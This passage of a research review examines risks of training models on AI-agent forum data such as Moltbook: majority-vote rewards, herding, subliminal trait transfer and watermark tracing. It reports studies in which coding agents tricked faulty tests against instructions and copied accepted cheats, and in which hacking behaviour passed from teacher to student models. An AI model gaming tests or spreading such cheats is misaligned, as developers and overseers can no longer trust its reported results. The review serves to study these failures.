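Rahman and colleagues did get a small Llama model to learn from majority votes, after training it first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority voting seems to work best for models that are already fairly reliable on the subject. A developer would have difficulty knowing in advance whether a model is that reliable on the mixture of subjects on an agent site.

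### When the majority shares an error

Suppose a model has to say whether 2100 will be a leap year, and 60 percent of its answers are wrongly yes because they check only whether the year is divisible by four. A majority of five answers will be wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 64 about 95 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in such votes. The vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky, which more answers can fix, or because the model's most common answer is wrong, in which case more answers make a wrong verdict more likely.

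When the majority answer is wrong, training on it makes the model more likely to repeat it. If the penalty for drifting from the latest model has weight 1, each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 2.7. If the majority is wrong every time, the correct answer's share falls from 40 percent to 20, 8 and then 3 percent. With an external check, that share would instead rise to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the most common answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

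This calculation covers a single question, but a training step combines hundreds. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured the direction in which a step moves the model's weights. In all five models studied, majority votes moved the weights in the same direction as correct answers would have, within the margin of error. Mistakes on unrelated questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out.

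To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards in two ways. They compared the resulting directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing 20 percent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which penalized long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. Reversing about 30 percent by the common rule reduced it to −0.13.

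Errors on an agent site, then, matter most when they have a common cause. The database resets on the recreated websites probably caused scattered errors, which would do little damage to training. The voters' shared taste for certain kinds of text is more dangerous because it affects every question in the same way. A few widespread misconceptions could also be harmful if the site keeps returning to the same problems.

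The study does not rule out a later collapse, because its main training runs lasted only about 20 steps of 256 questions, or roughly 5,000 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after about 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Even in the study's short runs, rewards based on correct answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard mathematics test from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while rewards based on majority votes raised it only to 77.2 percent.

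Researchers have proposed several ways to delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop training. Training on the third of the problems with the strongest initial agreement also delayed the collapse. Using majority answers from the original model throughout made training more stable and left performance about the same, but Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed answers pushed the model in the right direction much less than fresh ones did. These results could both hold if fixed answers neither worsen nor improve as the model changes.

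*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a reworded version. In experiments, its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rewording should help with mistakes that depend on phrasing, but a model that hasn't learned the rule for century years will probably get the reworded question wrong too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead verifies answers with a tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer and moves the method back toward an external check.

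### When agents can see one another's work

Majority voting in these experiments counts separate attempts, but agents on a forum can read the thread before they answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating by giving coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The only way to pass was to write code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

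When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but they also had a practical reason to copy the cheat, since it was the only example of code that passed.

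Rejecting a cheat afterwards did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

Vaid's large networks are the closest match to a forum. Each of 256 agents saw code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed the tests. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings about the faulty test held cheating to 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

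A developer could easily mistake this spread for independent confirmation. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter for duplicates would have missed the connection. Warnings were also much less effective once the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label.

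It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid did not train any models, so his results do not show whether training on accepted cheats would make the behaviour permanent.

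The experiments probably overstate how often cheating starts, because Vaid planted most of the first cheats and every problem had a faulty test. Results also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

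Sharing honest results does not always help agents either. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Agents could use part of their token budget to see another agent's last choice and its payoff. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe others, but three language models earned 30 to 52 percent less per token when they could do so, although only the largest drop was statistically significant.

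The agents generally copied good options. For one model, the copied option was better than the agent's own best discovery in 93 percent of comparable cases. The problem was that once a group had found a good option, its members stopped looking for better ones. Some agents also spent so long deciding whether and whom to copy that they ran out of tokens before choosing an option.

The researchers then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy skill files for an instruction-following task with automatic checks. At equal total cost, access to other agents' skills raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for GLM-5.3-Flash, but neither gain was statistically significant. By the end, the five skills in a GPT-OSS group typically all descended from one early revision, while groups that could not share had nearly five separate lines of descent. If agents on a forum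 behave similarly, five agents who recommend the same method may all be repeating one agent's discovery.

Spreading observations over the run might help. When Jha and colleagues limited each agent to four observations spaced across the whole run, GLM finished 3 points above agents working alone, with a standard error of 1.1 points. When all four observations came early, the advantage mostly disappeared, probably because the other agents had not yet produced much worth copying.

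### How much checkable work agent sites contain

A developer who wanted to harvest solved problems from Moltbook would first have to identify the posts that contain them. Chen and colleagues sorted 231,080 posts from the site's first three weeks by keywords such as "built", "tutorial" and "workflow". Roughly 15 percent of posts in the launch phase were about how to do or build something, rising to 18 percent in the last week. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, looked only at titles and counted 1,755 such posts out of 28,683, or 6 percent. The share depends on how such posts are defined, and neither study tested whether the shared skills worked.

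The larger study's count is about 36,000 posts, twice the number of problems in DAPO. But a post is useful as an external check only if it has a clear task and a way to test the result. One of the most popular how-to posts described a skill that turns a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for his commute. A program could confirm that the skill produces an audio file, but not that the summary is accurate or that the doctor finds it useful.

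Problems in the form of questions are scarce as well. Only about 10 percent of post titles in the larger study had a question mark. In the smaller study, the philosophy community had the highest share of questions, but few answers in philosophy can be checked.

The comments contain little testing. For the smaller study, two researchers classified 138 comments from five threads. They classed 22 percent as praise and agreement, 19 percent as spam, and 12 percent as applying what the post had taught. Their example of applying it is "Saving this to my local learnings", which shows that an agent kept the advice but not that it tried it.

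In the larger study, 93 percent of comments responded directly to the post and only 7 percent to another comment, so agents seldom had exchanges in which one tries a fix and another responds to the result. The data include at most the first 100 comments on each post, which may exaggerate the pattern in long threads. By the third week, most posts had no comments.

Popularity would be a poor way to find the exceptions. In the smaller study, how-to posts averaged 181 comments, about four times as many as conceptual posts. The podcast post alone had about 74,000, nearly a quarter of the how-to total. Some of those comments probably came from the accounts that flooded the site in early February.

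Security reports, which made up about 4 to 6 percent of posts in the larger study, are more promising. The post about the weather skill reported another agent's scan and named the collection scanned and the type of rules used. With the same files and rules, a developer could repeat the scan and turn it into a training task without relying on votes or comments.

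## Experiments on training models with text that models wrote

A developer who trains a model on posts that passed a test or won votes also trains it on the posts' style, vocabulary and their authors' traits. The model may therefore pick up habits that neither the test nor the voters selected. The most direct evidence on this comes from an experiment with text from Moltbook.

### Fine-tuning on Moltbook posts

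For *The Moltbook Files*, released in May 2026, researchers collected about 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, on the titles and text of the posts. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on to its weights, with the add-on's size set by its rank. The weakest of three settings used rank 64 and one pass through the data, and the strongest used rank 256 and three passes.

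As a control, the researchers repeated all three runs on an equal number of Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which each model chose the true answer, and an alignment score out of 100 with its 95 percent margin of error.

| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
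| | Medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| | High | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| | Medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| | High | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

The strongest Moltbook setting cut truthfulness roughly in half, from 0.366 to 0.187, but the control, Reddit posts, also cut it to 0.214. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the two models differ by 22 answers, which could easily be chance. At the weakest setting, the Reddit model did worse by 18 answers. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a chat model on forum posts, whoever wrote them. A third dataset, such as encyclopedia articles, would have shown whether the problem is specific to forum posts or whether any raw text undoes some of a chat model's training.

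The control is imperfect because the researchers matched the number of posts but not the amount of text, and they could only assume that people wrote the Reddit posts. They also tested only one base model.

The alignment scores come from another model, DeepSeek-3.2, which graded answers to questions that detect emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become harmful in general after narrow training, for example on insecure code. *The Moltbook Files* describes a consistent decline, but the model with the strongest Moltbook training scored 92.5, almost the same as the original. If the margins are right, only two models scored clearly below the original, and both had trained on Reddit. The scores are therefore no evidence that agent posts misalign a model more than human posts do, although the margins are too wide to rule out a sizeable difference.

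Chat questions may also have been a poor test for a model trained on posts. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment appears most strongly when the test task is the same kind as the training task, while a change of topic matters less. A model trained on posts might therefore change most in how it writes posts.

The experiment did not use votes. Every post counted equally, including spam, so the result applies to training on raw agent text, not to using a reward signal harvested from agents. A developer who kept only popular posts would have a smaller and different dataset.

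Before releasing the dataset, the researchers masked 48 strings that looked like access keys for online services, 140 likely passwords and seven likely recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. A program can find such strings by their form, but that method doesn't work for a trait that shows up only as a slight bias across thousands of ordinary posts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

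In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarize the original experiment, which went as follows:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to the trait.
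3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The owl preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

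Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point, and a simplified calculation shows why it matters. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$, and let fine-tuning have given the teacher the weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

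$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever the input, even a list of numbers. This does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two, and the overlap can be negative. The calculation applies only by analogy to a teacher that got its trait from an instruction.

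The study by Gisler and colleagues is closer to a forum, because agents mostly post prose. The teachers were copies of GPT-4.1 nano told to love an animal, and they paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, students trained on 10,000 of its paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

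The content of the sentences made little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins was still 18 points higher, the opposite of what a reader checking those sentences for bias would have expected.

### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt (standing instructions) used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

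In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that teacher and student must share their initial weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported exceptions to this claim and to Nief and colleagues' result. They found transfer with full fine-tuning, and between models with different initial weights, training data and architectures.

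Transfer was much weaker between models that did not share a base. Among small Pythia students that shared a base with their teacher, 97 percent developed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent passed that threshold, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

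Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer who harvests a forum has only the text that the agents posted, not these probabilities.

That distinction also limits what the most worrying results imply for agent sites. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed push to a model's internal activity. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. They made a teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by hacking, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for these sequences tried to hack in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In a harder test, the teacher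 had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. Students with access to its probabilities partly learned the function, but students that saw only its text learned only the answer format.

Text alone was enough to transfer a simpler skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, from which they removed anything about counting or spelling. Training a student model on the answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 44 percent, while a student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. Restricting the training to one part of the network raised the student's accuracy to 60 percent.

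### Why correct answers can still carry a trait

Suppose a program can be laid out in two equally good ways. An ordinary copy of a model uses layout A half the time, and a copy with some hidden trait uses it 55 percent of the time. A developer runs the second copy's programs and keeps those that work. If both layouts fail equally often, 55 percent of the kept programs still use layout A. In a set of 10,000, that is 500 more than expected from an ordinary copy, or ten standard deviations, which is plenty for training to pick up. No single program looks unusual, and to notice the difference, a reviewer would have to know which feature to count.

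Tang and colleagues found something similar in their number sequences. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer. In OLMo, another family of models, they produced only 5 to 36 percent, which means that much of the signal there must have been in the order of the numbers.

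An external check protects the accuracy of the answers but not everything else the model learns from them. Askin and colleagues cite work on realistic training pipelines in which removing the episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed. In their own experiments, student models of a misaligned teacher became misaligned even though the training prompts were harmless. Further training on good answers from almost any task reversed the misalignment, which is reassuring if the developer notices the problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

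On an agent site, the amount of transfer depends largely on whose models wrote the posts. If most came from other companies' models, the evidence suggests that little would transfer. A closed loop, in which a company trains its next release on posts that its last release wrote, recreates the conditions for strong transfer if both releases start from the same base model, as the teacher and student did in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Restarting from the base model each time wouldn't prevent the transfer, because the student in those experiments was also a fresh copy. A company whose models write much of the site, as Anthropic's may do on Moltbook, would have more reason to worry than Meta.

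The effect would probably be weaker on a forum, because agents there have different owners and personas, while in these experiments a single teacher wrote the whole dataset. Quirks that differ between agents may partly cancel out, but a trait that all copies of a model share would remain.

### Traits that pass through scores

A developer could try to avoid the problem by using the community's votes and none of its text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a simple version of this. Student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model that preferred one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The students received no text written by the judge. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, to separate the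 effect of the preference from the other effects of training.

In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's preference shifted reliably toward the judge's animal. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed stopped the transfer in both cases tested. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, which is relevant to votes because votes also rank posts.

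The shifts were small. In most of the 17 combinations, the odds of one animal over the other differed by less than 8 percent between the twin runs, and the names students gave when asked rarely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family, or from larger judges of the same family. When judges were told to favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student had moved reliably toward the judge's preference by the end of training in four of twelve combinations and away from it in two.

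An agent site would supply a much noisier signal than a judge that scores every attempt. Still, these results mean that excluding the agents' text doesn't completely exclude their traits, at least when the voters run on the same model that is being trained.

### Bias over several rounds

None of these experiments follows a model through repeated releases. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated several rounds in which the model served one group of users better and the other group gradually left. In each round, the current model answered prompts from both groups, and its answers became the next training set. The share of prompts from the disadvantaged group fell on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model performed. The simulation can therefore show what happens if these users leave,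 but it does not test whether poor performance would make them leave.

One task was to continue American news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and Wang and colleagues treated the right-leaning group as the advantaged one. They then used a classifier to measure how many continuations leaned right on a balanced set of test articles. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 56 percent at the start to 71 percent after three more rounds of training, each continuing from the previous model. Training on real articles on the same schedule raised it to only 60 percent, so most of the increase came from training on the model's own text rather than from the changing mix of users.

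Retraining from the base model in every round reduced the drift, and the right-leaning share ended at 65 percent, compared with 61 percent for real articles. Users leaving clearly sped up the bias when each model continued from the last, but made little difference on this task when training restarted from the base.

A developer monitoring general ability could have missed the change, because in the run that reached 71 percent, the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points.

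In a second task, models also increasingly favoured non-creative qualities in answers as creative-writing prompts became rarer. In mathematics, the gap in accuracy between the two groups, easy and hard problems, shrank. Wang and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, but the smaller gap benefited nobody because the models were also getting worse at mathematics overall.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds slowed the political drift but did not reverse it. It worked better on the second task, where the results came close to those with real data. Wang and colleagues also designed a remedy in which the model writes four answers to each prompt and a scoring rule favours those that are fluent and close in content to a reference text. The method also draws extra samples from the disadvantaged group. It reduced bias more than the four alternatives on the news task and was the next best after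 keeping old data on the second task.

For the news task, the reference text was the article's real continuation, so the remedy adds outside information in every round. A new post on an agent site, however, has no original to compare it with.

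## Tests of measures that limit the feedback

A developer would want to know how strong the feedback on an agent site is before trying to weaken it, and Hardt's theory offers a way to estimate this. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce feedback on video apps, image generators and small simulations, but none of these tests used a full loop on an agent site.

### Estimating the feedback from two retraining steps

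In Hardt's model, votes combine a stable signal with the influence of the deployed model. The stable part is the same in every round, so it cancels out when a developer subtracts one model's scores from the next model's. Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the scores from three successive models, and $\delta$ the penalty on large predictions. Hardt proves that

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,b, \qquad b = \frac{\langle f_2 - f_1,\; f_1 - f_0\rangle}{\lVert f_1 - f_0\rVert^2}$$

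where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two changes post by post and averaging. The stable part of the votes is then $(1+\delta)(f_1 - b f_0)$. Dividing it by $1-\beta$ gives the point that retraining without a penalty would eventually reach if $\beta$ is below 1.

In the earlier example without a penalty, a good post of quality 8 scored 2, 2.6 and 3.14 in successive rounds. The second change (0.54) is 0.9 times the first (0.6), so $\beta$ is 0.9. The stable part is $2.6 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, and dividing it by 0.1 gives the correct quality, 8. This method takes two rounds, whereas ordinary retraining took 22 to remove nine tenths of the error.

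Those are average votes, and the method is very sensitive to noise. A chance error in the middle score raises one of the two changes in score and lowers the other, which makes the feedback look weaker than it is. If chance typically moves each score by 0.2 votes, the estimate of $\beta$ comes out near 0.8 however many posts the developer includes. The formula then gives a quality of 5 to both the good post and the bad one, whose score went from 8 to 7.4.

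Real votes are much noisier. If a post is expected to get four upvotes, its actual count typically differs from that by about two. A developer would have to treat 100 similar posts as a single item to reduce the noise to 0.2, and 10,000 to bring the estimate for the good post to 7.9.

The method also assumes that the site and its voters don't change between the two steps. Suppose many owners switch models between the steps, and the new voters like the good post slightly more, so its stable part rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Its third score becomes 3.24. The estimate of $\beta$ from this post alone rises to 1.07, which suggests runaway feedback, and the formula gives the post a quality of −7. Hardt shows that the comparison mixes the feedback with any change in the voters, and a single series of models can't separate the two without further assumptions. Measuring between releases would keep the voters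 stable but miss the feedback from owners switching to the new model.

### Showing some posts at random

An experiment within a single week avoids this problem, because the same voters judge every post. The developer can change where posts appear and measure how the votes change. *Performative Power* (2022) gives an example from search advertising, where moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21 percent of the second slot's average.

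If the developer knows how likely agents are to read a post at each position in the feed, it can divide the post's votes by that probability to separate the post's appeal from its position. Suppose two posts each appear in 1,000 feeds. The first is at the top, where 80 percent of agents read it, and gets 40 upvotes. The second is in tenth place, where 10 percent read it, and gets 8. The weighted counts are $40/0.8 = 50$ and $8/0.1 = 80$, so the second post appealed more to the agents that read it.

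*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains how shuffling reveals these chances. In a shuffled feed, every position holds equally good posts on average. If the top position gets eight times as many votes as the tenth, agents are therefore eight times as likely to read the top post as the tenth. Adding position to an ordinary regression is easier but less reliable. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) warns that any aspect of quality missing from the regression can look like an effect of position.

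Weighting makes chance matter more for buried posts. The second post could easily have received 5 votes instead of 8, which would have tied it with the first. Weighting also can't help a post that nobody could see, so the developer has to move some posts from later pages to the first page at random.

Randomizing what people see makes the feed worse while the experiment runs, as *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) notes. A test site described in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* limited the harm by inserting unseen items only from the 21st position down. For a large company, the harm is manageable. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes a five-week Netflix experiment that randomly promoted categories of titles to eight groups of about a million users each. The experiment changed what people saw no more than the company's routine tests did.

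Random display also changes who sees a post. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a short-video app that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. Across the same 5,486 videos, the same 12,472 users watched an average of 33.6 percent of a video when the app had recommended it and 13.3 percent when it was random. Nearly three quarters of the gap came from differences between recommended and random showings of the same video, probably because the recommender had chosen viewers who would like it. Random display therefore measures a video's appeal to the average user. On Moltbook, where agents' individual tastes are hard to detect, measurements from random and recommended display might be closer.

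The random showings were hard to replace with a statistical correction. Subtracting each user's average and matching the overall level removed 80 percent of the error in the categories' average watch shares but only 21 percent of the error in the differences between categories, and it didn't reliably improve the categories' ranking. The researchers got better results when they used nine days of random showings to estimate a separate correction for each category. The error over the next eight days was 0.025, compared with 0.053 for a single correction applied to all categories.

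### Hiding the vote counts

A random position does not make a vote independent if the agent can see how others voted. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment on human music markets with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

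Some populations saw no recommendation counts. When the researchers split one of these in half, the two halves favoured nearly the same songs. Other populations saw the running counts, with the titles still in random order. For all 13 models, seeing the counts made the agents' choices diverge from those made independently, on average by about nine times as much as in the human experiment. For 12 of the 13, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Sorting the list by popularity usually made the herding worse.

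People's choices moved back toward independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the agents' choices did so inconsistently. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs by real bands and could choose how many to try. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, so newer models may be less of a problem as voters. However, even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves.

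These results favour showing voters on an agent site a random sample of posts in random order, with the vote counts hidden. Agreement among the voters would then be better evidence of a stable signal, but it could still come from the preference for model-written text that many language models share.

A developer could instead try to remove popularity from the reward afterwards. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) subtracts each item's average predicted appeal from the reward used to train a recommender. On a dataset of beauty products, this raised the number of different items that were at least one user's top recommendation from 837 to 1,830. The remaining reward reflects how one user's taste differs from everyone else's. Agents' tastes may differ little, and if good posts appeal to all agents, subtracting the average would remove the quality signal along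 with the effect of herding.

### Choosing outside data

Even if votes were measured cleanly, the loop could still narrow what the model writes. Reference data counteract this by adding material that the voters did not select. After their image generators drifted toward airplanes or cats, Wei and colleagues designed an algorithm to choose which outside data to buy and how much.

The developer first lists the types of output to protect, the minimum share $\theta$ for each, and the cost of collecting one example of every type. Let $\lambda$ be the share of training data that comes from the loop. In the worst case, the voters select no examples of a protected type, so the outside data must supply the whole minimum. The type's share of the outside data therefore has to be at least

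$$\frac{\theta}{1-\lambda}$$

Suppose a developer wants at least 10 percent of a model's posts to contain tested code, and 60 percent of the training data comes from the site. Tested code must make up at least 25 percent of the outside data. The algorithm tries many values of $\lambda$, finds the cheapest outside data that meets every minimum for each one, and keeps the cheapest combination. If the model reproduces its training mixture exactly, the minimum holds in every round, whatever the voters prefer.

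In the main test, Wei and colleagues required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of a generator's pictures. These were the expensive types, costing 25 to 30 units per picture, while airplanes and cars cost 1. The simulated voters initially preferred airplanes. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

| Outside data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
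|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The algorithm's mixture met all four targets for a third less than the larger even mix. Part of the saving comes from the choice of comparison. If the shares rise steadily between the two even mixes, an even mix with about 67 percent outside data would also have met the targets, at a cost of roughly 55,000, which would reduce the saving to about 20 percent. Each setting had only one run.

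The saving also came from ignoring types that were not on the list. The chosen data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing prevented those types from disappearing. A developer using this method would have to know in advance which kinds of post were worth keeping.

The algorithm did worse with text. Its guarantee fails when a model does not reproduce its training mixture, and GPT-2 had produced far less world news than the theory predicted. Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up at least 15 percent of the model's articles, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40 percent. With 90 percent outside data, nearly half of it world news, the model's output reached only 14.0 percent world news. An even mix with half outside data had reached 12.1 percent for less than half the cost.

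For an agent site, human ratings are the most obvious source of outside information. A developer could pay people to rate a random sample of posts without showing them the votes. This could expose preferences that agents share but people don't, such as the one Laurito and colleagues found for product descriptions written by GPT-4. But human raters are susceptible to flattery, and they often can't tell whether a technical claim is true.

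Real-world results are harder to fake. Examples include a security scan that someone else can repeat, a forecast that comes true and a code change that a programmer keeps. Such results exist for only some kinds of post, so a developer would still need other data to protect the rest. Votes from old models that nobody updates would keep the target fixed, but those models may have the same tastes as the new ones.

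### Tracing where text came from

Added data can limit the feedback loop only if it comes from outside the loop, and a fresh copy of the web no longer guarantees that. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the company Ahrefs, which found some machine-written text in roughly three quarters of about 900,000 new web pages.

Watermarks can help identify such text. When a language model has several acceptable next words, a watermarking system slightly favours those that a secret key selects. Someone with the key can check whether a passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked text from its Gemini apps in this way since 2024, and that Anthropic uses a similar method for every Claude model released after August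 2, 2026. An EU rule requiring companies to make generated content detectable took effect that day.

A developer running a loop mainly needs to recognize text from its own earlier models. This is easier than recognizing machine text in general, because the developer already has the watermark key for its own models but would not have the keys for other companies' models. In September 2026 there was still no public tool for checking Claude's watermark, although Anthropic had promised one.

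Marked text is harder to detect in short forum posts. Suppose favoured words make up on average 50 percent of unmarked text and 60 percent of marked text, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked posts. It would catch about 54 percent of marked posts that are 147 words long, the average for Moltbook posts that got a response. It would catch about 12 percent of marked posts that are 34 words long, the average for ignored posts.

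Watermarks are weaker in code because code leaves a model little choice of words. When Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published watermarking method on two open-weight models, detection on code was close to chance. The watermark lowered the share of correct programs by three percentage points for one model and had no measurable effect for the other. Posts with testable code, which are otherwise the best material for training, are therefore among the hardest to trace.

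Rewriting or translating a post weakens the mark too. A filter that removed all marked text would also discard some human writing, because a watermark shows that a model handled the text, not that it came up with the ideas. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's mark also appears on text the model only proofread.

*What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) explains that a missing watermark is even less informative. Anthropic did not watermark its existing models at first but planned to do so later, according to *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026). *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) cites 2025 tests of several popular models that found no strong evidence of watermarks. Posts from Moltbook's first months, which include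 many of its most upvoted, are therefore probably mostly unmarked, and nobody can mark them now.

Filters can't reliably identify the source of unmarked text from its style. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that style alone cannot establish a document's history, since people can write like models and can revise a model's text until it reads like their own. On an agent site, a filter would also have to tell one model from another, because nearly all the text is machine-written.

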